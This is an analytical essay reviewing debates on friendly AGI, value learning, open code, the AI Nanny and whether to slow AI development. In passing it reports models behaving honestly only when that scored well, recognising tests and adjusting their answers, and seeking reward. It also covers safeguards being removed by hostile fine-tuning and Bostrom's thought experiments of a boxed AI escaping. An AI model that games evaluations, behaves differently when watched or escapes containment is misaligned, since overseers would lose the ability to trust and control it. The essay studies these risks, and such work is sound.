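
They think an ethically mature mind would balance all six. The order of lessons matters too, because a machine that hasn't yet learned to share with its peers will get little from a lecture on abstract justice. Teachers also have to follow their own principles where the machine can watch them, or its memories of what they did will conflict with what they told it. Goertzel and Pitt planned to try this in a video game, with human players teaching characters controlled by OpenCog.

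The proposal's weak point is that OpenCog's goals would at first lead it to seek its teacher's approval. A machine can win approval by learning what pleases the teacher, much as the late o3 checkpoint was honest mainly when it believed honesty would score well.

### Goals that stay put

Goertzel and Pitt would give an AGI one or more top goals, let it work out subgoals for itself, and have these goals govern much of its activity, though not all. Each top goal would sit in a network of related concepts, so that much of its influence might remain even if the machine lost the goal. One of the top goals would be to understand the others better. They would not model this goal system on humans, because people drop their goals, pursue several that conflict, and often abuse power when nobody checks them. Human empathy also has roots that a machine lacks, such as a baby's physical contact with its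 parents.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2015 essay, in which Goertzel expects superintelligent machines to outgrow their goal systems. The two positions are consistent if the goals are meant only to guide a machine early in its development. But if the machine then outgrows the goal of friendliness, people lose that protection when they most need it, because the machine is by then far more intelligent than they are.

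### Slow growth and a society of machines

An AGI that understood its own code might improve it, become more intelligent, and so get better at improving it. Goertzel and Pitt regard comparisons of this process to a nuclear chain reaction as more poetic than scientific, and think that unknown bottlenecks might slow it down. They would still limit how much an AGI improves itself in isolation, by giving it a built-in motive to consult people and other AGIs about changes to itself. They point out that this is almost the opposite of "AI boxing", the proposal to confine an AGI and limit its contact with the world. Consultation would slow the AGI's improvement somewhat, so developers racing each other would have a reason to skip it.

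Goertzel and Pitt take the idea of a community of AGIs from Omohundro. If many machines have roughly equal power and similar ethics, the others can correct one that goes wrong. They could do this better if they could read each other's thoughts, so Goertzel and Pitt favour designs that store much of their knowledge in explicit form. OpenCog's plans included Psynese, a translator between one machine's concepts and another's, but as of 2012 nobody had built it.

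Goertzel and Pitt admit that such a society is "no protection" against a member that suddenly becomes far more intelligent while its ethics change, because the others would be too weak to stop it. As a partial answer, they suggest that one machine might struggle to seize the others' resources, which could give the community time to respond if the takeoff was slow enough. The seventh recommendation therefore depends heavily on the fourth. They don't discuss the drawback of machines sharing a design. Such machines can read each other more easily, but they will also share the design's faults and may not recognize a fault they all have.

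### Bob Jones and the Martians

This leaves open which values the top goals should contain. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), which is roughly what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were. A highly specialised program would work this out. Goertzel and Pitt prefer what they call Coherent Blended Volition (CBV), in which people work out a shared set of values by talking to each other.

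They give the example of Bob Jones, who often feels a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. CEV would leave out the killing, because Bob at his best wouldn't want it. Under CBV, Bob would instead explore possible futures in detail with people who disagreed with him, a method that helped to bring a peaceful end to apartheid in South Africa. If it emerged that his real fear was an invasion, the group might agree on a strong planetary defence and no killing. This would blend their views rather than average them, and it would succeed only if everyone agreed that it kept enough of what mattered in their own view.

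Goertzel and Pitt object that there are many ways to write a CEV program, and choosing between them would take subtle human judgement. They also see no strong reason to think people's wishes would converge, however wise people became. These are serious objections, but CBV has the opposite weakness, because it starts from people as they are. If everyone taking part hates Martians, they may never raise the objection that a wiser humanity would.

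CBV also has to grow from a workshop to 8 billion people. Goertzel and Pitt hope that better internet tools will make this possible. They mention that in 2007 the New Zealand police let the public help draft a policing law on a wiki. They also suggest that an AGI could moderate the discussion. But a moderator that summarises everyone's views and picks out the conflicts has a lot of influence over the result, so the AGI would be influencing the goals of machines like itself.

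### Cox's ethics of negotiation

J. Gray Cox would include the machines in the conversation as well. In *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI*, Cox (2015) objects to the usual picture of ethics, in which one person gets the answer by applying a principle to the facts. The principle might be Kant's, to act only on rules that everyone could follow, or Bentham's, to produce the greatest happiness. Philosophers have never agreed on a principle, and Cox fears that a superintelligence that studied ethics would conclude that no moral view is better than another, and so that it had no reason to be friendly to humans.

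Cox's alternative is negotiation, which he illustrates with a case from Michael Sandel's course at Harvard. A doctor has four patients who each need a new organ and a fifth who is healthy but unconscious, and must decide whether to kill the fifth to save the others. One student proposed taking the organs from one of the four, who would have died anyway, to save the other three. Sandel said that this spoiled the philosophical point. Cox thinks a teacher should encourage such answers, because good negotiators look for options that nobody has suggested. The example is awkward, though, because the doctor still kills a patient without asking that patient.

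Cox would also replace the Golden Rule with a "Rainbow Rule": "Do unto others as they would have me do unto them." The Golden Rule works well among people who want similar things, but an AGI may want very different things from humans, so it should ask them what they want. He treats this as a guideline and not a formula, because everyone in a negotiation can agree to something that harms people outside it. His third change is to treat objectivity as impartiality instead of a universal law, like the impartiality a historian reaches by considering more sides of a story.

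The hardest problem for Cox, which he raises himself, is that a superintelligence could be far more powerful than humans. Athens negotiated with the weak island of Melos by demanding total surrender. Negotiation protects the weaker side mainly when the stronger side needs something from it, and a superintelligence might need nothing from humans. Cox's answer is to tie early AGIs as closely as possible to human languages, cultures and living systems, so that the AGIs come to value them. He even prefers fuel from sustainably harvested wild forests to large fields of solar panels. This might give humans more time, but he accepts that more powerful machines could break these ties.

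Cox's paper ends with a draft law for the United States. Applicants for federal AI research funding would have to predict how their work would affect the chances of friendly and wise AI, and later report whether the prediction was right. Agencies would spend at least 1% of their AI research funds on ethical and social questions. The draft leaves "friendly" and "wiser" undefined because Cox sees defining them as part of the research.

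Researchers could test his main claim by training AI negotiators with his method and then varying how much power the negotiators have. If the negotiators treated the weaker party worse as their own power grew, they would have learned to bargain without learning to respect anyone.

### Would the lessons last?

Goertzel's *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016) proposes two theses as rivals to Bostrom's orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. The value learning thesis concerns machines up to human level, and the value evolution thesis concerns what they later become. IEET published an earlier version that sets out the conditions for each.

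The value learning thesis applies to a system that grows from below human intelligence to human level while people teach it human values, consistently and thoroughly, in real situations. The system must also have little computing power beyond what it needs to meet its teachers' requests. Goertzel thinks such a system will very likely come to hold human values rather than fake them, because holding them is easier. Lies soon become complicated, he argues, and people who live in a foreign culture often end up sincerely adopting it.

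He took the idea partly from Richard Loosemore, who had argued that an AI which misread "maximise human happiness" as an order to put everyone on a dopamine drip would have shown its faults much earlier, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to put a red block on a green one. Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, replied that such stories are still useful because they show laypeople that no simple rule in English captures what humans value.

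Loosemore's argument is good evidence that a capable machine will understand what people mean, but weaker evidence that it will care. Teachers correct the mistakes they can see, and a sonnet in place of a block is easy to see. The machine could also simply learn what earns reward, which may be easier than either acquiring sincere values or keeping up an elaborate pretence.

The o3 results look like a case of this, but they don't refute the thesis, because that run included no safety training and so didn't meet Goertzel's condition of thorough teaching. The evidence against him would be stronger if a system that had received such teaching and had little computing power to spare still behaved differently when it thought nobody would check.

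Recent evidence on whether taught values persist is fairly encouraging. Jagadeesh and colleagues took a model they had trained in beneficial traits and an earlier model that had no reinforcement learning, and trained both to give bad medical advice. On three general tests of alignment, the earlier model's scores fell by an average of 0.36 on a scale up to 1, and the beneficial model's by only 0.10, though both gave much worse medical answers. The comparison doesn't establish that the beneficial training made the difference, because any long course of reinforcement learning might make a model's habits harder to change. Teaching values early may also help. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), models exposed to the desired values from the start of training still scored higher than the others on tests of values after further training on chemistry, though every model's scores fell.

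The value evolution thesis starts from an AGI that already has human values and improves itself carefully, studying each change and undoing the bad ones. The AGI must also accept that a mind depends on its patterns, not on what it is made of. Goertzel claims that the range of minds it might become, and the likelihood of each, will closely resemble those for humans with the same values who upgrade their brains just as carefully.

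Goertzel doesn't claim that today's values will survive. Each step may look fine to the mind that takes it, but the end result would look bizarre or outrageous to that mind's distant ancestors. He expects the same of upgraded humans.

Goertzel says the thesis could fail if the material a mind is made of matters after all, or if small differences between humans and machines grow into large ones. He replies to the second concern that if small differences grow, humans will also come to differ from one another just as widely. But humans and machines could each vary widely and still differ as groups.

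Nobody can test the thesis directly, because there are no humans upgrading their brains to compare with, but some experiments test something close to part of it. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's replies. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six and lasted through more than 100 revisions in the longest run. However, the point at which a model stopped revising depended more on which model it was than on the aim it was given. Two Claude models stopped in every run, while GPT-4o stopped in only 11% of its runs. This is slight evidence against Goertzel's thesis, which requires different kinds of mind with similar values to change in similar ways. The study measured only the content of the prompts, not how the models behaved.

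*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports that when a coding agent could revise its values at every round, the differences between starting values shrank about threefold on one benchmark. If self-improvement generally reduces these differences, teaching good values at the start will matter less than Goertzel hopes.

### Open code and the charge of vanguardism

OpenCog is open source, so anyone can read and change its code. Yudkowsky's institute helped found the project but later came to prefer closed development. Goertzel and Pitt distrust self-appointed elites and note that a secret group can fall to a raid, a takeover or a single defector. They also cite the programmers' saying that, with enough people looking, every bug is easy to find.

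In 2015 Goertzel accused Bostrom and Yudkowsky of "vanguardism", the belief that the world can trust only a small, exceptionally rational group to build friendly AI. He relied on three passages from Bostrom's book. In one, Bostrom writes that an international project to build safe superintelligence would have to be "an extremely tightly controlled joint enterprise", perhaps with its scientists cut off from the outside world. In another, he writes that a project sponsored by all of humanity through the United Nations could still "employ only a single scientist". In the third, he suggests that progress on the control problem may depend especially on extreme intellectual ability.

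Goertzel takes Bostrom to be advocating that governments hand AGI to a tiny elite, and wonders whether the lone scientist in Bostrom's example would be Yudkowsky. The passages support only part of this. Bostrom does prefer secrecy to openness here, and thinks the brilliance of the researchers may matter more than their number. But the lone scientist is an example of what is possible "in principle". Bostrom uses it to show that many people can have a say in a project's aims even if few work on it, which isn't rule by a vanguard. Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer whom Goertzel quotes, makes the better objection that whoever has the guns and money will control the few. Giving many people a say in the aims does little if those who have the machine can ignore them.

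Goertzel concedes that someone with bad aims could copy open AGI code in private and use it to build killer robots or an evil superintelligence. In 2012 he and Pitt took some comfort in terrorists rarely being good engineers, though they said nobody could quantify this. This is less reassuring in 2026, because AI agents can do much of the engineering. Companies also release models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, anyone can download. The best of these are only some months behind the strongest closed models.

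Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it and easily remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that as few as ten hostile examples can compromise a model's safety training. Retraining can also weaken safeguards by accident. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, further training on chemistry lessons raised the success rate of one kind of attack on the safeguards from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%, but a terrorist would leave those examples out.

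Openness also has benefits. An outsider could look for reward-seeking in Olmo 3 only because its makers had published versions from different stages of training. But the saying about bugs fits readable code much better than billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. On balance, Goertzel's case for openness is good for models that can't do catastrophic harm but gets weaker as models become more capable, so he should have given his concession more weight.

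### The AI Nanny

Although Goertzel is very wary of small groups with great power, he proposes building an AI Nanny (he and Pitt call it an "AGI Nanny"), a machine of at least human intelligence with the power to watch and police the whole world. It would have no inclination to reproduce or radically change itself. It would forcibly stop anyone from building highly advanced AGI, molecular nanotechnology or radical brain enhancements too early. Once people understood AGI and its ethics well enough, it would give up control and let the singularity go ahead.

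Goertzel and Pitt list some of the difficulties: they don't know how the Nanny could come to power ethically, it might behave in ways that nobody predicted, and a rival team might use a copy of its code to rush ahead. In 2015 Goertzel granted that the Nanny would be a kind of police state, but thought that compassion and an end to material scarcity would make it unlike any in history. He said the argument had fewer and smaller holes than Bostrom's but was not conclusive.

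The plan still conflicts with Goertzel's attack on vanguardism, because some group would have to build the Nanny and choose what it forbids. It also needs a machine that keeps its original goals until its job is done, and Goertzel doubts that a superintelligence would. He could reply that the Nanny wouldn't be a superintelligence or try to become one, but it would have to stay ahead of everyone trying to build something more intelligent than itself, and then presumably decide for itself when to hand over power.

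## Should AI development be slowed, and could it be?

Goertzel's Nanny would hold AI back by force until people understood it better, but Agar sees no need to hold it back. In his 2016 paper, he accepts that no one yet knows how to control a superintelligence, and that a hostile one would probably defeat us. He still thinks we can reasonably expect to solve the control problem, because the work that creates a superintelligence will also solve that problem. Other authors in the journal ask whether any government could stop AI development if it wanted to.

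### Batteries and a Tyrannosaurus

Agar distinguishes unsolved technical problems that researchers roughly know how to approach from those they don't. In 2015 the best electric car, a Tesla, could go 435 kilometres on one charge. He supposes that nobody could yet build a battery that would take a car 600, but designers knew roughly how to get there by continuing the sort of work they were already doing. Fetching a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous is a problem of the second kind. Time travel may not break any law of physics, but no existing line of research leads to it, so it would be odd to start building a cage for the animal. Agar thinks the control problem is of the first kind, and infers that delaying AI would only delay the solution.

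Agar was right about batteries, as the range of electric cars passed 600 kilometres within about five years. But battery designers had a number to improve and a long record of improving it, and in 2016 nobody had a similar record for controlling AI. The trend Agar could point to was that machines were getting more capable, which is also where the danger comes from. Timing also matters more for control, because a battery that comes five years late only limits how far people can drive in the meantime, while a method of control is useless if it comes after an uncontrolled superintelligence.

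Part of the argument has held up. Researchers could look for reward-seeking in o3 only because somebody had built o3, and nobody could have learned the same thing by reasoning alone in 2014. That is a good reason to build more capable systems and study them, but not to build them at any particular speed. Longer gaps between models would give researchers more time to study each one.

### Two claims about extinction

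Agar accuses Bostrom of running together two claims:

- **A.** Progress in AI will probably produce a superintelligence that forms the goal of wiping out humanity, and we could probably do little to stop it.
- **B.** If a superintelligence formed that goal, we could probably do little to stop it.

Agar argues that only A would justify delay, and that Bostrom's thought experiments support only B. In them, Bostrom takes the machine's side and finds a way round every precaution. An AI shut in a box with no means of moving anything might generate radio waves by shuffling the electrons in its circuits, or might talk its guard into letting it out. Agar thinks the machine must win such a contest because it is by definition far more intelligent. He adds that if this were the right way to see the problem, a delay would be useless and we should give up AI completely.

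The distinction is sound, and it resembles Goertzel's complaint about treating the possible as probable. But Bostrom doesn't need a claim as strong as A. A machine can kill people without having their deaths as its goal, as Agar recognises when he compares us to ants on a kitchen bench. Bostrom need only claim that a superintelligence will probably have some goal that people obstruct, and he supports this with the instrumental convergence thesis. Agar's reply deals mostly with machines that turn malevolent.

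Agar and Bostrom also agree on more than Agar suggests. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's main arguments, Bostrom concludes that developers must shape a machine's goals because confining it fails. Agar's solution, giving machines a moral education, is one way to do that.

### Clumsy machines

Agar expects this education to work because agency, the ability to make plans about the world and carry them out, comes in degrees. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but couldn't plan a trip there. Agar calls such a system a clumsy agent. In animals, thinking evolved as a tool for acting, so the two developed together. Computers never had to act because their users acted for them, but Agar thinks they will acquire agency gradually.

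People would therefore get many attempts. If a glitch makes a cleaning robot ram people, someone will notice and fix it. A system built to study cancer that instead came to want people to have cancer might reveal its goal by recommending tobacco and sunbeds to those nearby. It might kill its operator by cutting off the oxygen to her room, but to start a nuclear war it would have to outwit the people who control the weapons. Agar borrows Alan Turing's suggestion that engineers should build a machine like a child's mind and then educate it. He thinks they would find this easier than parents do, because they could rewrite any code that caused problems.

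Correcting a weak agent teaches you only about the faults it can't hide. A parent who punishes every lie they catch may end up with an honest child or a skilful liar, and for a while the two will look the same. A modern model's goals aren't written in lines of code that engineers can edit, so engineers retrain the model and test it again. Agar's argument depends on a long period in which agents are capable enough to show how they would use real power but too weak to conceal it. The o3 research found that some models can already recognise a test and adjust their answers, so that period may be short.

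It may also be short because agents are improving so fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and it has since needed longer ones.

METR used to estimate that the time horizon doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, it was growing about tenfold a year by then, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing. The tasks are mostly software work with easily checked answers, and Epoch AI's *have ai capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not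 have sped up as much where checking is harder. Agar was right that AI would gain agency by degrees, but it has done so quickly.

Like Goertzel and Pitt, he expected a community of AIs to restrain any member that turned unfriendly. He saw no reason to expect one machine to get far ahead of the others, and so far none has. But a balance of power protects those who hold some of the power. The European empires checked one another for centuries, but this did very little for the people they colonised.

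### The morning jog

Agar admits that AI research raises the risk of extinction by superintelligence "from zero to low", but he thinks the benefits justify this. He compares it to jogging, which slightly raises a healthy person's chance of dying of a heart attack that morning but is still rational because exercise does more good than harm. His main example of a benefit is CanceRx, a constantly updated model of cancer proposed by the machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos. It would find patterns in patients' data and work out how to treat each new patient.

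The jogger, however, chooses the risk and gets the benefit, whereas AI developers impose the risk on everyone, including people who will never use their products. In fairness to Agar, a government that delayed AI would also impose harm on the patients who died waiting for a cure. The objection suggests that developers shouldn't be the only ones who decide whether to delay, but it doesn't settle that question.

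Agar gives no figure for "low", so suppose it means 1%. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so AI would have to bring forward a complete cure by eight years to save that many lives.

That compares AI with no AI at all. For a delay, the sum is different. If a year's delay puts off the cure by a year, it costs 10 million lives, and it saves lives overall only if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than

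10 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.125 percentage points.

A year's delay that reduced the risk from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth it. About 170,000 people die every day from all causes, or 62 million a year. If a superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, and not only those from cancer, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk by almost 0.8 percentage points to be worth it. That is most of a 1% risk but only a small part of a 20% risk. So people who disagree about delay may disagree about how big the risk is and how much an extra year would reduce it. These calculations leave out future generations, and counting them would greatly strengthen the case for delay.

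Another problem with the CanceRx example is that Agar himself says many of AI's benefits will come from work on solving complex problems, not from efforts to build conscious robots. If he is right, a government could slow the development of autonomous agents without slowing cancer research, provided it could tell the two apart.

### Did Bostrom ask for a delay?

Agar writes that Bostrom "urges" us to delay human-level AI until we have solved the control problem, but cites no page for this. He does quote Bostrom's comparison of humanity to small children playing with a bomb. Chace, in *book review superintelligence*, quotes more of the passage, where Bostrom says that the sensible thing would be to put the bomb down gently and find an adult, but that the chance of everyone doing so "seems almost negligible".

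*Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the fourteenth chapter of Bostrom's book, reports his view that faster computer hardware is probably bad, partly because it would bring machine intelligence sooner. It also reports that speed looks better if only people alive today count, since advanced technology might save them from dying. Bostrom's general principle is to hold back dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and to speed up those that reduce it. The argument map also includes a point in favour of starting early, which is that society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way, so an early start gives it longer to get ready. This is close to Goertzel and Pitt's reason for building AGI soon.

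In public, Bostrom mostly asked for more research on the control problem, which he thought would help most. The Register (2015) quotes him as saying, "Technology will not wait for us." He repeated the request in an interview, Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*. Agar's "urges" is therefore too strong. Bostrom would have liked superintelligence to come later, but he pressed people to work faster on controlling it.

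He has since moved closer to Agar. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that with a superintelligence's medicine they would have 1,400. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

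(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety research makes progress, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. A long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and nearly pointless if it is very slow. In many cases he considers, he recommends getting to AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

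Bostrom's paper counts only the interests of people already alive, a standpoint he chose and one that favours speed. He has not exactly changed his mind, since he notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could be best if future generations count too. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the position he sees in the paper accelerationism and says he finds it abhorrent in present circumstances.

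### Precaution and Joe Caveman

Goertzel described the dispute as a conflict between two principles he took from the transhumanist philosopher Max More. The precautionary principle imposes a duty to protect the public once scientists find a plausible risk, and allows that protection to be relaxed only if further findings support doing so. More's proactionary principle starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate. Under this principle, anyone who proposes a restriction should judge the risks by science instead of popular fear, consider the opportunities that would be lost, and keep the restriction in proportion to the likelihood and size of the harm.

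Goertzel favours the second. He imagines Joe Caveman warning his friends that farming could kill everybody, and says that humanity did not get beyond apehood by being precautionary. But early humans ran their bold experiments in separate bands, so a failed harvest would have killed one band while others went on hunting. Nobody can confine the effects of a superintelligence to one group in this way.

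The proactionary principle also supports Goertzel less than he thinks. If restrictions should be proportional to the size of the harm, even a small chance of extinction could justify severe ones, as he concedes Bostrom might argue. The precautionary principle is difficult to apply because delay also carries plausible risks, such as an engineered disease that a more advanced AI could have stopped. Both principles therefore require estimating the risks of development and of delay.

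### Could a government ban it?

Goertzel and Pitt thought it very unlikely that governments would manage to ban AGI research. One case they considered was a ban after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that useful human-level AGI is coming fairly soon. By then, they argued, the benefits would be too tempting, and even if some countries banned the research, others would continue it during negotiations. Cheating would be hard to detect because running a computer program, unlike testing a nuclear weapon, doesn't shake the ground. A treaty might have time to work only if progress stalled after the Sputnik moment. A failed ban could be worse than none, since it would leave AGI development to countries that cared less about ethics.

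A ban before the Sputnik moment would have to restrict ordinary software. Goertzel and Pitt couldn't imagine the United States forcing people to go back from Google to the AltaVista of 1997, or capping the IQ of video game characters, which would only create a black market in games with smarter ones. They also couldn't see how to write the law. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests of progress towards AGI and reached no definite conclusion. Goertzel and Pitt did find one precedent in nuclear power, where governments had slowed development. But that was a single industry with modest economic benefits and immediate risks, and it was clear what counted as a reactor.

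In 2015 Goertzel added that AGI would be harder to regulate than nuclear weapons, which need special materials and expensive machinery. He expected that stopping all the dangerous technologies would take a global police state, and that even this probably wouldn't work. The point about machinery has not held up well, because companies now train the strongest models in huge data centres full of specialised chips, and a data centre is much easier to find than a few programmers. This is why the ban that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares now propose, as Bostrom describes it, covers computing infrastructure as well as advanced AI itself. It also covers research into better algorithms, which would be far harder to police.

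### Hibbard's middle way

Goertzel and Pitt mostly discuss whether to ban AGI or let it go ahead, but the same journal had already published a case for something in between. Hibbard (2008), in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, argues that our laws and customs rest on assumptions people rarely question, such as that all humans have roughly the same intelligence and basic motives. Intelligent machines would make these assumptions false. A human can know about 200 people well, whereas an intelligent machine on a large server might know billions, and could use that knowledge to predict and influence politics. A company could build a mind that cared only about profit. With intelligent weapons, a small group could rule without needing citizens to fight for it.

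Hibbard would therefore allow a mind to have much more than natural human intelligence only if it valued the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. He wanted "regulated development", a middle path between a ban and total freedom, and pointed out that nobody would let people experiment freely with nuclear weapons. He hoped a popular movement, like those for consumer safety and the environment, would bring about this regulation. He had already called for such a movement in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005). The treaties against chemical and biological weapons would be precedents for banning weapons more intelligent than humans.

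Hibbard argued for public control over the goals of AI systems rather than the speed of their development. He agreed with Goertzel and Pitt that a complete ban was impossible in the long run, but he drew a different conclusion, because a government that can't stop a technology may still be able to set conditions on it.

Hibbard's own condition would be very hard to enforce. An inspector would have to know what a mind values, and the o3 experiments show how easily good behaviour can depend on who the model thinks is scoring it. Hibbard was also reassured that the most technically advanced countries were democracies, but China, now a leading developer of AI, is not one. Goertzel and Pitt worried that regulation might push development into more permissive countries or underground.

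### What has happened since

The Sputnik moment has arguably come, and Goertzel and Pitt's main prediction has held, since no major government has banned AGI research. But they were wrong to be confident that governments would leave existing AI products alone. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy until late April. The regulator didn't need to define AGI because it could apply privacy law to a particular product. Still, temporarily restricting one product in one country is a much smaller step than stopping research.

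Some AI researchers have also called for a slowdown, although Agar called worries about superintelligence "somewhat eccentric" and compared them to worries about an alien invasion. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in which it asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, was among those who signed, but the leading laboratories did not pause.

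Milder rules have met with suspicion as well. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused the AI company Anthropic, which had supported some regulation, of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules that would suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, since a rich company can afford safety assessments that might put a small rival out of business. But self-interest doesn't make a proposal wrong, and rules for the most powerful models would apply first to companies like Anthropic.

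One mild rule would require a 90-day wait before a much stronger model could help build the next one. If the time horizon grows tenfold a year, it takes about 110 days to double, so it would less than double during the wait. Even if a superintelligence could prevent every death and the wait delayed it by the full 90 days, the delay would lead to about 15 million deaths, so the wait would need to reduce the chance of extinction by only 0.2 percentage points to save as many lives. The delays from several such waits would add up, and each wait would be justified only if it really improved safety.

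Countries haven't made an agreement on pacing AI development, so it is unknown whether they would keep to one. Agar's central prediction is also unsettled. Developers have had the repeated attempts he said they would get, and have used them to fix many faults in weak agents. But they don't yet have a method of control that anyone should trust with a superintelligence, and at the current pace they may not get many more attempts before they need one.
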